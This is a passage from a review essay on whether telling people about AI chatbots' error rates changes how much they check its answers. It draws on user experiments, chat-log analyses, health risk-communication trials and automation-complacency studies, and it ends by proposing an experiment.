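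This experiment can't show what better-calibrated beliefs do, because the scores didn't make people's beliefs better calibrated. In all four groups, participants had more confidence in the AI's right answers than in its wrong ones, and the scores didn't significantly widen that gap. This may be because the researchers deliberately left the scores uncorrected, as a present-day product might, and uncorrected scores often overstate how likely an answer is to be right. The experiment does show that a display can change how much people check without changing how much confidence they have in the AI.

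Checking may also have helped too little. The questions were hard enough that one participant who felt very confident and reported checking carefully by web search got only half of them right.

### People who always check and people who never do

In their experiment with a chatbot that was wrong on three of six questions, Yazan and colleagues found that most people were consistent in whether they checked its answers outside AI tools. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one page outside AI tools for every question, 63 did so for none, and 54 did so for only some. Neither the chatbot's correctness nor the particular question made a difference to whether people opened such a page.

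People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult sources other than AI tools. One wrote, "I kind of blindly trust it." People who knew more about AI didn't check significantly more often, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong, possibly because they were better at judging what they found.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes drive their decision to verify. Their evidence can't establish this, because they didn't vary trust at random and measured it only after the task. By then, a participant who had checked every answer could have found three mistakes in the chatbot's answers, which might well have lowered her trust, so low trust may be a result of checking as much as a cause of it. The same problem affects another result, that people were more likely to open outside pages if they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. They rated the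 difficulty after answering, when a search might already have shown them that the chatbot was wrong.

Consistent behaviour over six questions also doesn't show that habits are hard to change. Nobody told these participants how often the chatbot was wrong, and every question was factual and carried the same small bonus for a right answer. A participant who thought the first answer was worth checking had much the same reason to check the other five.

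Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these messages by whether the user asked for evidence or confirmation, disputed the answer, or carried on. In about 29% of the messages, users asked for evidence or confirmation or disputed the answer.

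Users were slightly more likely to ask for evidence when the answer contained words expressing uncertainty. The ratio of users who asked for evidence to users who carried on was 1.10 times as high as after other answers, and the ratio of users who disputed the answer to users who carried on was 1.04 times as high. For example, if 10 users asked for evidence for every 100 who carried on after other answers, about 11 would do so after answers with such words.

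Even this small difference may not come from the wording. A chatbot probably expresses uncertainty more often about hard questions, and people may ask more follow-up questions about hard topics whatever the wording. Biswas and Lin controlled for the opening topic, the length of the answer, the model and the stage of the conversation, but not for how hard the question was or whether the answer was right.

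The logs also don't include clicks or searches outside the chat. A user who looked up an answer, found that it was right and moved on would count as having accepted it without checking. The study also counts asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" as checking, though this isn't verification because it involves no other source.

Users differed a lot, as did the participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the chatbot in more than 70% of those exchanges. But this figure describes conversations rather than people, so a high rate could reflect a run of bad answers instead of a suspicious user.

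### Risk information and health behaviour

Medical researchers have studied both links for longer and know much more about the first. In the second part of their review of single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues collected 282 findings on how large or worrying a chance seems, but only 67 on what people did or intended to do. They describe the evidence on changing perceptions as far stronger than that on changing behaviour, partly because many studies measure only people's immediate reactions.

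The three techniques with moderate or strong evidence of changing behaviour or intentions (framing, "1 in X" and anecdotes) don't depend on making beliefs more accurate. A company could use all three to make its users more cautious while leaving them with a worse idea of the error rate.

Trials of genetic testing can show whether accurate, personal risk information changes people's behaviour. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 18 trials in which people learned their genetic risk of a disease they could do something about. In one trial, smokers at a clinic all received help with quitting, and some also learned whether they had a gene variant linked to lung cancer.

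Learning about their genetic risk had no significant effect on whether people stopped smoking, ate better or exercised more. For smoking, the odds of quitting were 8% lower with the genetic information, but the margin of error ran from 37% lower to 35% higher. The small improvement in diet was on the border of statistical significance. People who learned they had a risky variant didn't clearly change more than those who learned they didn't. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a review that includes some newer trials, also found no evidence of better diet or exercise.

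Hollands and colleagues rate most of this evidence as low in quality. In some trials, the comparison group had also received a risk estimate, based on family history for example, so those trials measured only what the genetic result added. The review also didn't pool data on what people believed afterwards. If a trial showed no effect, the participants may have ignored the information, or believed it and carried on as before.

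Sheeran, Harris and Epton avoided this problem in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) by including only experiments that had succeeded in making people more concerned about a risk. On average, these experiments changed intentions by 0.31 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.23. An effect of 0.23 means the average person who received the message took more precautions than about 59% of those who didn't. So changing what people think about a risk changes what they do, though not by much.

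The effects were larger when experimenters also made the precaution less burdensome, or persuaded people that it worked and that they could manage it. When people became more worried and more confident on both points, the effect on behaviour rose to 0.45.

These figures describe only the second link, for messages that increase concern. Many messages barely change beliefs, which is the first link. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a review of studies on vaccination, includes messages whether or not they changed beliefs. On average, the messages increased people's sense of risk by only 0.16 standard deviations and had no significant effect on their intention to get vaccinated.

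Two weak links produce an effect that is very hard to detect. Suppose a message raises people's sense of risk by 0.16 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of concern changes behaviour by half a standard deviation. The effect of the message on behaviour is then

0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 standard deviations

Researchers would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Most experiments on AI error rates are far smaller, so many of them would miss a real effect on behaviour.

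Checking a chatbot's answer is also much easier than giving up smoking. Sheeran and colleagues' results suggest that people respond more to a risk when the precaution is easier to take, so information about errors might change AI users' behavior more than genetic results changed smokers' behavior. But most wrong answers are less frightening than lung cancer, which might weaken the effect.

### Seeing failures happen

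Research on industrial automation suggests that experience changes how much people check where a warning does not. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its diagnoses by clicking to display readings such as tank levels and gas flows, and the software logged every click.

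The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. During training, the aid then worked perfectly for half of the students and failed to report two of ten faults for the other half.

| In the test | Only heard about failures | Also experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute when the aid reported no fault | 14 | 19 |
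| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

Students who had experienced missed faults watched the system more closely and were far more likely to notice the first fault the aid missed. By the second missed fault, the other students had caught up, apparently because they had learned from the first that the aid could miss faults.

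In both groups, students looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, and when the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave some students wrong diagnoses during training. Those students later verified diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to become more careful only about the kind of failure they have seen.

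Students who checked more tended to make better decisions in this experiment. Those who spotted the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading needed to show that it was wrong.

The groups were tiny, and they differed in more than whether students heard about failures or saw them. Students in the first group heard only that failures were possible, while those in the second could work out that the aid missed about two faults in ten. That number alone might have made them more watchful. To find out, the researchers would have needed a third group who read that the aid had missed two of ten faults but never saw it miss any. The researchers also didn't ask the students how reliable they thought the aid was, so it is unclear whether the missed faults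 changed behaviour by changing beliefs.

Manzey and Raja Parasuraman's later review of such studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is more pessimistic. It concludes that both experts and beginners make these mistakes, and that training or instructions can't prevent people from following automated advice too readily. The spacecraft results fit this view better than they first appear to, because even the students who had experienced failures mostly accepted the wrong diagnosis.

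### Why might accurate beliefs change so little?

The simplest explanation is that the messages hardly change beliefs. This fits the vaccination studies and the faces experiment, where the average belief was almost the same in both groups. It may also fit many experiments on stated accuracy in which nobody measured beliefs.

Another possible explanation is that people's beliefs change, but not enough to justify different behaviour. The man with the headache, for example, should read the leaflet even if his chatbot rarely gets doses wrong, so a more accurate belief shouldn't affect what he does. This must account for some cases, but it doesn't explain the faces experiment well, because nearly everyone there would have scored higher by following the AI more often.

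Habit looks like a strong explanation in Yazan and colleagues' data, but it can't be the only one, because people can change how much they check, at least within a session. People randomly assigned to see scores on reasoning steps clicked links substantially less, and two missed faults made engineering students more watchful.

In both of those experiments, people responded to something specific, either the steps of one answer or a kind of failure they had seen for themselves. An overall error rate gives them nothing that specific to act on. This seems the most promising explanation for why such rates have weak effects, and it would also explain why the operators became careful about only one function of the aid. But the evidence comes from separate experiments on very different tasks, and nobody has compared general and specific information about errors while recording beliefs, checks and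 decisions in a single experiment.

### An experiment that would test both links

Such an experiment would need a reliable source that people can check quickly. Participants could ask a chatbot about medicines, with the official leaflet one click away, and software would record whether they opened it. They would estimate the chatbot's error rate before reading any message, immediately afterwards and again at the end.

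The researchers could use two versions of the chatbot, one wrong on 4% of a large set of test questions and the other on 20%, and tell each participant the true rate for their version. During the experiment, everyone would see the same answers, taken from questions on which the two versions had agreed. Yin and colleagues used a similar method to vary the stated accuracy without lying. The two groups' messages would differ only in the number, so a general reminder to be careful couldn't explain any difference between the groups. A third group would read a message of the same length without a rate.

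The effect of beliefs on checking would then be

effect per point of belief = difference in checking / difference in believed error rate

Suppose people who read that a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time believe, on average, that it is wrong 15% of the time, and check 46% of its answers. People who read "4%" believe 7% and check 38%. The two groups differ by 8 points in both belief and checking. If the stated rate affects checking only by changing what people believe, each extra point of believed error rate leads people to check one more answer in 100. The stated rates differ by 16 points, so beliefs differ by only half as much as the stated rates.

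The researchers should also set the bonus for right answers so that checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above about 10%. If checking were worthwhile at both 4% and 20%, people with perfectly accurate beliefs would check everything in both groups, and the experiment would find no effect.

Another group could review 20 real answers before they start, with the wrong ones marked, while a matching group reads only how many of the 20 were wrong. This would compare seeing errors with hearing about them. A further group could learn which kinds of question produce most of the errors, to compare specific information with general information. A few of the answers in the main part would have to be wrong, so the researchers could see whether people aimed any extra checks at those answers and whether they corrected them.

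If most people habitually check either everything or nothing, researchers would need more participants, because asking each person more questions would add little information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who check, they would need about 350 people in each group, seven times as many as Villavicencio and colleagues had. They would need fewer if they first recorded how often each person checked without any message.

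The estimates and the logs would then show at which step the message stops having an effect. If people who read "20%" still believe 7%, the message has failed and needs different wording. If they believe 15% but check no more than the others, even though checking would be worthwhile, habit or effort is the more likely obstacle. If they open the leaflet more often but their answers don't improve, they are either checking answers that were already correct or missing the errors when they look.
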